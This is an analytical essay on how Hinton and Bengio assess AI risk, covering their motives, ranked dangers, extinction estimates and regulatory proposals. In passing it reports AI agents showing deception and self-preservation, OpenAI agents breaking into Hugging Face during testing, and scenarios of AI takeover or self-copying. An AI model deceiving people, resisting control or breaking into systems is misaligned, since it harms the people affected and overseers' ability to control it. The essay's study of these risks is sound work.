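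Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported Hinton as saying that people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. Hinton had said something similar in 2023, when he told The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" to say we would be better off without AI, and compared AI to fossil fuels. In his October 2026 letter, Bengio also wondered about a better past, one in which he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them, which, unlike Hinton's, would have required him to act differently.

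The "normal excuse" Hinton gave the Times, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, is only partly convincing. Others would very probably have developed deep learning, since several people discovered backpropagation independently, but it might have taken them longer. Most computer scientists thought neural networks were hopeless, and Hinton says in the Stockholm interview that he kept going because he is "very good at ignoring what other people say". If he and a few others had been less stubborn, there might now be more time to prepare. Hinton partly conceded this in 2024, when he told reporters that his research might have been unfortunate because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected.

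Hinton also told TMTPost that when he was helping to develop AI he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". That is plausible for the 1980s but not for 2015, when he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorize people, and that he was continuing his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He worked for Google for another eight years. He could reply that governments would be at fault for misusing AI, and that his research was not wrong, but he was certainly aware of the risk by 2015.

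Bengio says that love of his research kept him from believing it could do harm. In his 2015 remark, Hinton acknowledged that he also loved the research, even though he believed it would do harm.

Hinton does suspect other people of wishful thinking. According to The New Yorker, he thinks people find it comforting to doubt what AI can do, and that their doubts often come from an unjustified faith that humans are exceptional. He connected this with the deaths of two of his wives from cancer. When doctors gave his third wife, Jackie, a year or two to live, the couple studied the statistics before choosing treatments, and she lived for three years. He described two approaches to AI, "denial" and "stoicism". With both cancer and AI, he said, everyone's first thought is to get rid of it, but it is important to recognize when that is a fantasy. Bengio and Hinton both reject denial, but Bengio describes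 being driven to act, while Hinton, at least in 2023, stressed accepting what he could not stop.

### What people know about their own reasons

There are good reasons not to rely on either man's account. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected evidence that people often can't identify the causes of their own judgements. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered.

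In another experiment, which bears more directly on Bengio, they gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The students rated the extract's emotional impact the same with or without this passage, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage then predicted how it would have affected them, and their predictions closely matched what the others reported.

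Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves with general theories about what usually causes what. These theories can be right, especially when the real cause is obvious, but an outsider can apply them just as well. Almost any stranger who heard that a scientist loved his work and had dismissed its dangers would guess that he dismissed them because he loved the work. Bengio's own statement therefore adds less evidence for that explanation than we might expect.

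Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position because they didn't want to look silly. Other psychologists objected that some of the studies used unsuitable statistics, and found evidence in one study that people did have access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it, and that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and looking back. Even if that is right, Bengio's account is still open to doubt, because he is looking back over several years and naming a cause.

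Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the limits of what people can know about themselves, accepts that motives can get in the way. People often try to block out unwanted thoughts, but researchers disagree about whether this works. Wilson and Dunn think a more common obstacle is that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness. Bengio's "natural defenses" sound more like blocking out unwanted thoughts than like this inaccessibility.

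A further problem is that people who change their minds can misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, whose subjects wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write them shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Other subjects, who had not changed their minds, remembered correctly.

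If Bengio had made this mistake, he would remember always having been worried, but he remembers the opposite, and his 2018 interview with Ford confirms it. He may still be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know the outcome. In October 2026 he wrote that AI researchers had predicted most of the current harms for years or even decades. But in 2016 those warnings were among many forecasts, and nobody yet knew which would come true. After the break-ins of 2026, an honest mistake could easily look to him like wilful blindness, which may be partly why he now judges himself more harshly.

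### Motive or forecasting error

Bengio was mostly right in what he told Knight in 2016 about the AI of the day, but he, like many others, expected too little to change. His later estimate of fifty years was not unusually long, judging by Bostrom's poll.

Bengio used an analogy from machine learning to explain how experts can make such an error without any motive. Two models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different predictions for cases the data doesn't cover. For example, given the numbers 1, 2 and 4, one forecaster might see doubling and expect 8 next, while another sees steps of 1 and then 2 and expects 7. Their predictions for the next number are close, but for the tenth number the first forecaster expects 512 and the second expects 46.

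Hinton gave The New Yorker an example of such an error. In the early 1970s the British government asked the mathematician James Lighthill whether AI research had any prospects, and he concluded that it didn't. Hinton said Lighthill was right if you assumed, as everyone did, that computers might become a thousand times faster but not a billion times. Hinton calculated that if a program had been running on a fast research computer since 1985, the same program started in 2023 on the fastest systems used for AI would catch up in less than a second. That is a speedup of more than a billion times, since thirty-eight years is about 1.2 billion seconds. Lighthill too had badly underestimated what machines would be able to do, though he was not an AI researcher trying to feel good about his work.

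More recently, Marcus also underestimated what language models would be able to do, even though he had spent years criticizing neural networks and would have lost nothing if they had turned out to be dangerous. Loving the work could also bias a researcher in the opposite direction. He may want to believe that it is harmless, but he also wants it to succeed, and that should have made Bengio expect human-level AI sooner.

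Still, two things suggest that Bengio's mistake was more than a forecasting error. He believed in his own method for improving machine reasoning enough to spend over two years on it, but according to his essay, he only began to see after ChatGPT that the method's success would bring human-level AI much closer, which he could have worked out earlier. He also believed, according to the letter, that someone else would necessarily solve the safety problem. He had no evidence that this was certain, and believing it gave him a reason not to change anything.

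Even so, the motive can't have been very strong, because he gave up a view he had held for decades within months of seeing good evidence against it. His first search for ChatGPT's failures looks defensive, but a scientist who knew where such systems usually broke down would have done the same.

Documents from the time could be better evidence than further recollections. Bengio evaluated Russell's draft, and his comments, if they still exist, would show whether he answered its argument or only praised it. His grant applications would be even more useful. Telling funders that neural networks might soon reason while telling journalists that human-level AI was decades away would suggest that he chose forecasts to suit the occasion. Ordinary error would be more likely if he gave both the same dates. We could also check his forecasts on subjects that threatened nobody. He was surprised by how well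 ChatGPT handled language, and since that prospect was not alarming in itself, his surprise counts in favour of ordinary error.

Comparing researchers would also help. If motives were a large part of the explanation, people who depend on AI for their income should play down the danger more than equally well-informed people who don't. The heads of the leading companies don't fit this theory well. Bengio writes in his letter that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. They have more to lose than he ever did, yet they still described the danger. He accuses them of doing too little about it, which is closer to what Hinton admitted in 2015 than to motivated reasoning.

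The ideal test of whether Bengio's career biased his views on AI risk would be to give the Bengio of 2016 a different career and ask him the same questions again, which is impossible. Hinton remarked in Stockholm that bias should be easier to measure in an AI than in a person, because an AI's weights can be frozen and people behave differently when they know someone is measuring them.

### The motives of people who warn

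Bengio's account of his motivated reasoning can also apply to his present views. He acknowledged this in August 2023, when he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking. He asked people with strong positions on both sides, "including myself of course!", to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

In early 2023, Bengio's interests mostly favored dismissing the danger. Accepting it meant doubting the value of his life's work, and he wrote that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. People seldom talk themselves into a conclusion that painful, so his change of mind is better evidence than a similar statement from someone who had always feared AI. His interests have since changed. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organization in Montreal that is trying to build safe AI, and in October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed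 more than $200 million to its work. If the danger turned out to be small, much of the case for LawZero would disappear. Bengio disclosed the funding in the same letter in which he confessed to motivated reasoning, but he didn't say that he might now have a motive to believe the danger is large.

In 2023 Bengio became more confident in a short timeline than his evidence justified. His love for his grandson, and his fear for him, may have contributed. But he may also have been overcorrecting because he had just been badly wrong, which would have produced the same overconfidence.

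The warning may even flatter the people who give it, since it implies that they invented something powerful enough to end humanity. Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, when few people took neural networks seriously. The New Yorker reports that he didn't mind that the film's world-destroying AI was a neural network, because he was pleased to see the technology portrayed as promising.

Bengio's remedy in 2023 was to take seriously every view consistent with facts and logic, including views he disagreed with. He wrote that this ruled out both certainty about doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction, though he had called such fears science fiction himself in 2018. He is less open-minded in his 2026 letter, where he rejects the companies' arguments for continuing the race and says he has "never been more confident" that people can build AI that stays under their control.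 That confidence is about his own organization's research, where by his own account he should be most careful.

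## Which dangers each ranked highest, and how the ranking moved

Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned about false images and text, job losses, threats to democracy, autonomous weapons, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the concentration of power, as well as extinction. They seldom rank these dangers explicitly. When they do, it is sometimes by which will come first and sometimes by which would do the most harm, so the table separates the two.

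| Year | Who | Nearest danger | Worst danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hinton | False images and text, then job losses | AI taking over |
| 2023 | Bengio | Manipulation of voters | Misuse at first, then loss of control |
| 2024 | Hinton | Surveillance and online fraud, then engineered viruses and autonomous weapons | AI taking over |
| 2024 | Bengio | Deepfakes and surveillance that weaken democracy | Loss of control, with abuse of concentrated power beside it |
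| 2025 | Hinton | Cyberattacks and job losses | AI deciding that it doesn't need people |
| 2025 | Bengio | AI agents that deceive people and protect themselves | Extinction or the end of democracy |
| 2026 | Hinton | Attacks on banks and power supplies, and inequality | AI taking over |
| 2026 | Bengio | AI agents that break into computer systems | The destruction of humanity |

### Hinton: from fake content to two kinds of risk

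In a May 2023 interview with the New York Times, Hinton listed the dangers roughly in the order he expected them. False photos, videos and text would come first and leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. Then AI would replace paralegals, translators and others who do routine work. Autonomous weapons and machines beyond human control would come last. Hamilton reported the same week that Hinton was also particularly concerned about people using AI to sway elections or wage war.

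In October, Hinton told *60 Minutes* that a whole class of people might become unemployed. *Fortune* called this his biggest worry "right now" and battlefield robots his longer-term worry. But that same month he told an audience in Toronto that he guessed AI would take over. Both reports can be right, because he saw job losses as the most immediate danger and a takeover as the most serious.

Hinton kept to this order in his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024. He said governments were already using AI for mass surveillance and criminals were using it for phishing, and that new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets might soon follow. He called all of these short-term risks. The longer-term threat, he said, was that people would create beings more intelligent than themselves without knowing whether they could stay in control.

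In June 2025, Hinton told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that people should distinguish between the risks from humans misusing AI and the risk that AI becomes very intelligent and decides it doesn't need us. He said most short-term risks came from misuse. He had spread his own savings across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brought one of them down.

Misuse and AI takeover need different remedies. An AI that does exactly what its user wants would solve much of the takeover problem, but it would also be useful to a terrorist. Governments are unlikely to cooperate fully against cyberattacks because they attack each other's computers. No government wants AI to replace people, so Hinton expects countries to cooperate on that one danger, though he doubts that they will do it in time.

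In May 2023 Hinton was already worried both about what Vladimir Putin would do with AI and about AI that creates its own subgoals. In September 2026 Ma quoted him as saying that an AI might come to want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor" who gives it its goal. He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people simply because that is how to get things done.

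Job losses don't fit either of Hinton's categories, since an employer who replaces a clerk with a program isn't misusing it and the program isn't acting for itself. But he has never stopped warning about them. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would gain the ability to replace many other jobs in 2026, according to Ma (2025). In November 2026, in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026), he warned of a huge gap between rich and poor that could tear society apart. He also warned that AI could shut down the global financial system or cause massive power failures. Attacks on systems like these had replaced fake content, which was first on his list in 2023.

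### Bengio: control, and who has it

Bengio first worried mainly about the misuse of AI and its threat to democracy. Loss of control became his main concern only in the months after he signed the pause letter, and he has remained worried about the earlier dangers too.

Bengio explains why in his 2024 essay on arguments against AI safety, which describes two problems. The technical problem is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. The political problem, which he calls the coordination problem, is that no institutions exist to stop a person, company or government from using such a machine to dominate everyone else. He argues that a perfectly coordinated world could do without a technical solution, because everyone could agree not to run any experiment that might create an uncontrolled AI. A technical solution would not remove the political problem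 in the same way, because it would not settle who controls the superintelligence.

By this reasoning the political problem is more basic, but loss of control is still the worst result. Bengio prefers democracies to autocracies and takes seriously the fear that China could use advanced AI to dominate, but he argues that if people lose control of a superintelligence, it won't matter which political system they preferred. He also predicted that leaders might cause a loss of control by racing to prevent a rival's supremacy, because centuries of war have made that danger familiar, while loss of control sounds speculative.

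He also still worried about voters. In the same essay he warned about a study at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about the person it was trying to persuade. Someone could train a later system on millions of conversations to make it even better at changing minds.

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he said he was deeply concerned by the deception and self-preservation that AI agents were beginning to show. That October he expected major risks in five to ten years, possibly sooner, and alongside extinction he mentioned the destruction of democracies, which he called less radical but still catastrophic (Fortune (2025)).

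By September 2026 the danger Bengio considered central had occurred on a small scale in the attack on Hugging Face. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, he warns about AI agents that can get past security and enter any company. He then lists agents that form a personal bond with people and persuade them to act against the common good, and later still AI that no longer needs humans in order to act in the physical world. He says that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity", but that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious. The headline is a little stronger than the full quotation, in which he says there is a reason that "companies are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He evidently agrees with them, but he was citing their alarm as evidence.

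By the autumn of 2026, the two men's rankings had become similar. Both saw cyberattacks as the most immediate danger and loss of control as the worst. Bengio still says more about who will hold power, while Hinton says more about jobs.

### The probabilities

Hinton's best-known estimate is 10 to 20%. He gave it on BBC radio in December 2024, and Lichtenberg reports it as the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for the chance that AI takes control from people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports from that interview that he thought a race between companies was adding to the danger. Three months later he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

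In September 2026, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) described the 10 to 20% figure as the chance of "societal collapse". A few weeks later, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

These are different events. People could lose control to AI and go on living, much as they do under a dictator, and society could collapse without AI being in charge of anything. Catastrophic harm includes extinction and much else, so it should be clearly more likely than extinction. Journalists chose some of the wording, but the number barely changes from one event to another. It is better read as a way of saying that the danger is serious than as an estimate of how likely any one outcome is.

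| Date | Who | Estimate | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Bengio | About 20% | Catastrophe | Unclear | ABC, Australia |
| June 2024 | Hinton | Over 50% personally, 10 to 20% allowing for others' views | Existential threat | None | Session with METR |
| December 2024 | Hinton | 10 to 20% | Extinction | 30 years | BBC; Lichtenberg |
| April 2025 | Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI takes control | None | CBS |
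| July 2025 | Hinton | 20% | Catastrophic harm | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | Hinton | About 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years | BBC *Newsnight* |
| October 2026 | Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | Constantin |

The September 2026 figure came up after Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about this, he more or less agreed, which astonished the presenter, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but said nobody knew how to work out a proper estimate. He also said he had once expected the danger within 30 to 50 years, then within 10 to 20, and now within perhaps ten or less.

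A figure of 10% sounds like the bottom of his old range, but the shorter period makes it more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, then:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 / number of years)

10% over 30 years: about 0.35% a year

20% over 30 years: about 0.74% a year

10% over 10 years: about 1.05% a year

By this measure, Hinton's lower number in 2026 implies more danger per year than the higher number in 2024. The risk is surely not spread evenly, because most of it would come after superintelligence arrives, but the comparison shows why we learn little from a percentage without a time span.

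Estimates also depend on whether they include the chance that superintelligence will be built at all. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and a 20% chance that it will have killed everyone by then, they are implying a 40% chance of extinction if it is built in that time. Someone else who says "40%", meaning only the risk if it is built in that time, holds the same view.

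Bengio's figure has a similar problem. The 20% that people often attribute to him comes from an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC. He may have derived it from the formula in his June 2023 FAQ, which gives 19% when every probability is a half. If so, it assumes no new regulation and counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe, so it would not be an estimate of extinction risk.

Hinton's two figures of June 2024 differ for another reason. In the session with METR, he said he personally thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but that he usually gave 10 to 20% because other people he knew thought the risk was lower. The higher figure fits his guess in October 2023 that AI would take over. The lower one may therefore reflect deference to his colleagues rather than a decline in his own concern.

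Experts are sensible to consider each other's views, but adjusting for them before announcing a number can mislead readers. Suppose Hinton puts the risk at 50% and a colleague puts it at 2%. A reader who averages the two gets 26%. If Hinton has already lowered his figure to 15% out of respect for the colleague, the average is 8.5%, which counts the colleague's opinion twice. Hinton's public figure may also stay the same while his private one changes.

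Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to all such numbers. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He also thought these predictions did harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. Companies train AI on Nvidia's chips, so Huang has a financial interest in the matter, but he is right that nobody derived the figure from data. Hinton himself had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", as Scribner notes.

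He answered Huang in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out what passengers lose by staying at home, and Hinton expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine. It also assumes the 10%, which Huang disputes. But Huang's position also depends on an estimate, and if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

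In 2024, Bengio accepted that nobody has a model for calculating AI's future risks like those scientists use to project the climate decades ahead, and that experts' guesses alone should not drive policy. He still thought those guesses were informative, and pointed to a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He argued that taking precautions against a 5% risk isn't like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability decisive.

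The survey illustrates how rough these estimates are. Its question covered both extinction and a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Some respondents got a narrower version, limited to cases caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause.

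By October 2025 Bengio was relying on a threshold instead of an estimate. He said even a 1% chance of extinction, or of losing our democracies, would be unacceptable, which makes the dispute between 5% and 20% irrelevant to him. This argument persuades only people who think precautions would lower the risk with tolerable downsides, but few people would need a more exact probability to agree that the question deserves serious work.

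### Hope in 2025 and early 2026

Both men have been more optimistic at times, each because of an idea for making AI safe. Hinton became more hopeful in August 2025, when he suggested building something like a maternal instinct into AI. He reasoned that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). He had mentioned the same example to Khatchadourian in 2015, but only as a minor exception to a pessimistic rule. In 2023 he said he had no simple solution, but by 2025 he was treating the example as a possible way to make AI safe.

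Hinton's optimism either faded or never extended to the rest of his outlook. In January 2026 he told *Newsnight* that he was "very sad" and that AI was "extremely dangerous", according to a summary by Stellar Moments. He has never publicly lowered his risk estimate of 10 to 20%.

Bengio said in early 2026 that LawZero's research had made him much more optimistic about whether people can build safe AI, and in his October letter he was still more confident about that than ever. His alarm in September did not reverse this view, because it concerned what companies were building in the meantime and how slowly governments were reacting. Even in the AFP interview he voiced some hope that the world could move towards democratic values and the sharing of power.

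Hinton's position that autumn was similar. In November, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI could really rise up and "exterminate" mankind, and he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He said people could still do many things to prevent it, but were putting nowhere near enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

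"Significant" could mean 10% or 50%, so we can't tell from his answer whether he had become more pessimistic. His shorter time span is better evidence that he had.

### Present harms and future ones

Some critics think AI's present harms should rank above extinction. Responding to the pause letter in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that imaginary future minds were drawing attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. Hinton gave them some reason to complain that May, when he told CNN that the concerns Gebru and others had raised inside Google were not as "existentially serious" as his.

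The science writer Philip Ball goes further, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well gain from this story, since a product that could end the world sounds worth investing in. But this can't explain why Hinton and Bengio believe it. Hinton quit his job at Google before he made his strongest statements, and Bengio never had a job at such a company. The claim could also be true even if it benefits the industry.

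Bengio himself told Ford in 2018 that talk of AI catastrophe was a distraction, so he can hardly treat that objection as foolish. By 2024 other people were asking him to keep quiet because such talk would "suck all the air out of the room". He answered that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change in order to protect the discussion of child labour. He would agree only if someone had a strong argument that a catastrophe was impossible. He added that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about AI's other harms both want governments to regulate AI, that many proposed laws cover both kinds of harm, and that opponents of regulation benefit when the two groups quarrel.

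The comparison with child labour is weaker than it looks. Climate change and child labour mostly occupy different experts and ministries, whereas biased hiring software and rogue AI agents may fall under the same law or the same safety institute's budget, so the two can compete. For example, a rule that applies only to the largest models would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a small, badly designed program.

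His point about common interests is stronger, and his own list of dangers supports it. Bender and Gebru object to concentrated power, which is also one of Bengio's two main fears about superintelligence. Independent inspection of AI companies would help with both their concern and his.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the objection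 as a claim about the public. The experiments didn't measure how ministers and funders divide their time and money, which is where the critics' case is strongest.

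## What they asked governments and companies to do

In the spring of 2023, Hinton asked almost nothing of governments. AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quoted him telling the MIT Technology Review conference, "I'm not sure there is a solution." He said people know they should stop burning carbon to address climate change, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Bengio proposed a dozen regulatory measures to the US Senate that July. Hinton has since backed many of the same ideas, usually later than Bengio and in less detail.

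### Slowing down

Hinton didn't sign the pause letter of March 2023, and thought it naive to expect competing companies and countries to stop. Bengio signed it despite similar doubts. In his 2024 essay, Bengio answered people who say that slowing down would deprive humanity of enormous benefits. He thought it might be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later so that people could learn how to control AI first.

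We can estimate how much safety such a delay would have to buy. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a one-year delay cost ten million lives, it would still save more lives than it cost, on average, as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than:

10 million / 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points

Someone who puts the risk at 5% would need the delay to remove only a fortieth of that risk. Even if the delay were responsible for all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points. But a delay lowers the risk only if researchers use it to make AI safer or governments use it to write laws, and we can't learn from the calculation whether they would.

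In October 2025 both men signed the Statement on Superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute initiative. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike the pause Hinton had not endorsed, the ban would let companies keep training stronger models as long as these weren't superintelligent, but it had no end date. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so a law would need to set its limit some way below that level.

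Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Maura Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Common Dreams adds that it would pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

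Hinton endorsed a slowdown that same month. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI and SpaceX backed the idea. Two days later Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that Hinton supported it too. In 2023 he had thought that no competitor would hold back, but that obstacle looked smaller once several were asking to slow down. Ma reports that he still told The Atlantic a slowdown by the companies was better than nothing but not good enough.

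In the same interview he said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, because it isn't meant to stop people developing things or getting rich from them. This fits awkwardly with a call to slow down, especially since he had just said that Congress might have only a year left to act. Bengio also uses a car analogy, but his car is speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson inside, and the driver would need to brake before steering could help much.

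Bengio told the UN that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. That rule is more usable than his statement a few weeks later, in October 2026, that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, the later statement would forbid almost any AI research and most of modern biology, and a regulator couldn't use it to choose between a reckless project and a careful one.

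### Licences, audits and insurance

Senator Richard Blumenthal described the July 2023 hearing as a search for ideas on how to regulate AI, according to the Press Herald. Bengio organized his ideas around four things that determine how much harm an AI could do: who has access to it, how well its goals match what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. Governments can act on each of these. They can restrict access, as they do with passenger jets, which very few people may fly. They can ban powerful systems that nobody has convincingly shown to be safe, monitor the computing power and data used in training, and limit what a very capable system may do on the internet.

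His list included licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent audits. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards. He wanted AI to get more scrutiny than the drug, transport and nuclear industries do, and he wanted criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities.

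Bengio proposed strict rules or bans on very advanced AI built with methods, such as reinforcement learning, that can give it goals nobody chose, until there was clear evidence that it was safe. Companies instead trained advanced models with reinforcement learning, which helped the models learn to reason through hard problems. A government that had followed Bengio's advice would have delayed much of the progress of the next three years, and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

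Hinton endorsed licensing the following spring, when he and Bengio published the final version of their joint paper in *Science* as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The paper asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Until such laws existed, it asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify in advance what they will do if a model has a particular dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise to stop training any model that can copy itself onto outside computers until its security team can prevent the copying.

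In 2026 Hinton compared AI regulation to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it. He told The Atlantic that the comparison had resonated with senators. He also wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models. But a drug can do little harm before it leaves the factory, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could use them, so a check before sale would have come too late. Bengio's requirement that developers show a system is safe to train covers this case, but it is much harder to meet because there is no model to test yet.

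*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) also called for compulsory liability insurance. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If better security halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million a year, so the company would have a reason to spend up to that much on security. An insurer also has money at stake in judging the risk correctly, which a company's own safety team may not have. Insurance works for a crippled bank or power grid but not for extinction, because no insurer could pay for the loss and there would be no survivors to compensate.

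Few of these measures became law in North America. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Bengio had recommended Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to the senators as an example of flexible regulation, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU went further with its AI Act, and Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code of practice on how developers can comply with it.

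Josh Hawley was the senior Republican at Bengio's Senate hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). More than three years later, he and Blumenthal were still pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two weeks after Solender's report, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Hinton blamed lobbying. He said the technology industry had "got to" Trump and called Trump's attempt to prevent any regulation crazy, according to The Daily Beast.

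Hinton doesn't see every restriction as a lasting solution. In September 2026 a senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but a single Republican objection blocked it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton thought a kill switch like this would not remain effective in the long run. This is consistent with his view since 2023 that a superintelligence could manipulate people, including whoever controls the switch. A switch could still be useful for less capable AI.

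### California's SB 1047

Hinton and Bengio came closest to winning a binding American law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose violations led to catastrophic harm.

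In a public letter in August 2024, Hinton and Bengio joined Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

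This was a reasonable criticism. With the computing power needed for a given level of performance falling about threefold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would have an equally capable successor two years later that cost about $11 million:

$100 million / (3 × 3) ≈ $11 million

Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the bill's limit on operations, but not its limit on cost. The bill would therefore have covered each new generation of the most capable models as long as developers kept spending more, but it would have missed cheaper models that had caught up with the previous generation. That gap is a good reason to add rules for cheaper models later, but a much weaker reason to have no rules for the expensive ones, where new dangers should appear first.

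A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require the outside audits or shutdown ability that SB 1047 would have required.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also set out to give governments a shared account of the evidence. After the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, he became chair of a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, similar in role to the UN's climate reports. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated advisers, and more than 70 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

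The reports summarize what researchers know about what general-purpose AI can do, its dangers and how to reduce them. They also record where experts disagree, but they don't recommend policies. Bengio thought the reports would also help with treaties, because governments will sign one only if they understand what they are trying to avoid.

Bengio signed the call for a ban on superintelligence between the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, so a sceptical government could suspect him of wanting a particular answer. The report's large panel and lack of recommendations partly guard against bias, but sceptics would have found it easier to trust a chair with no public position.

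### Limits on releasing model weights

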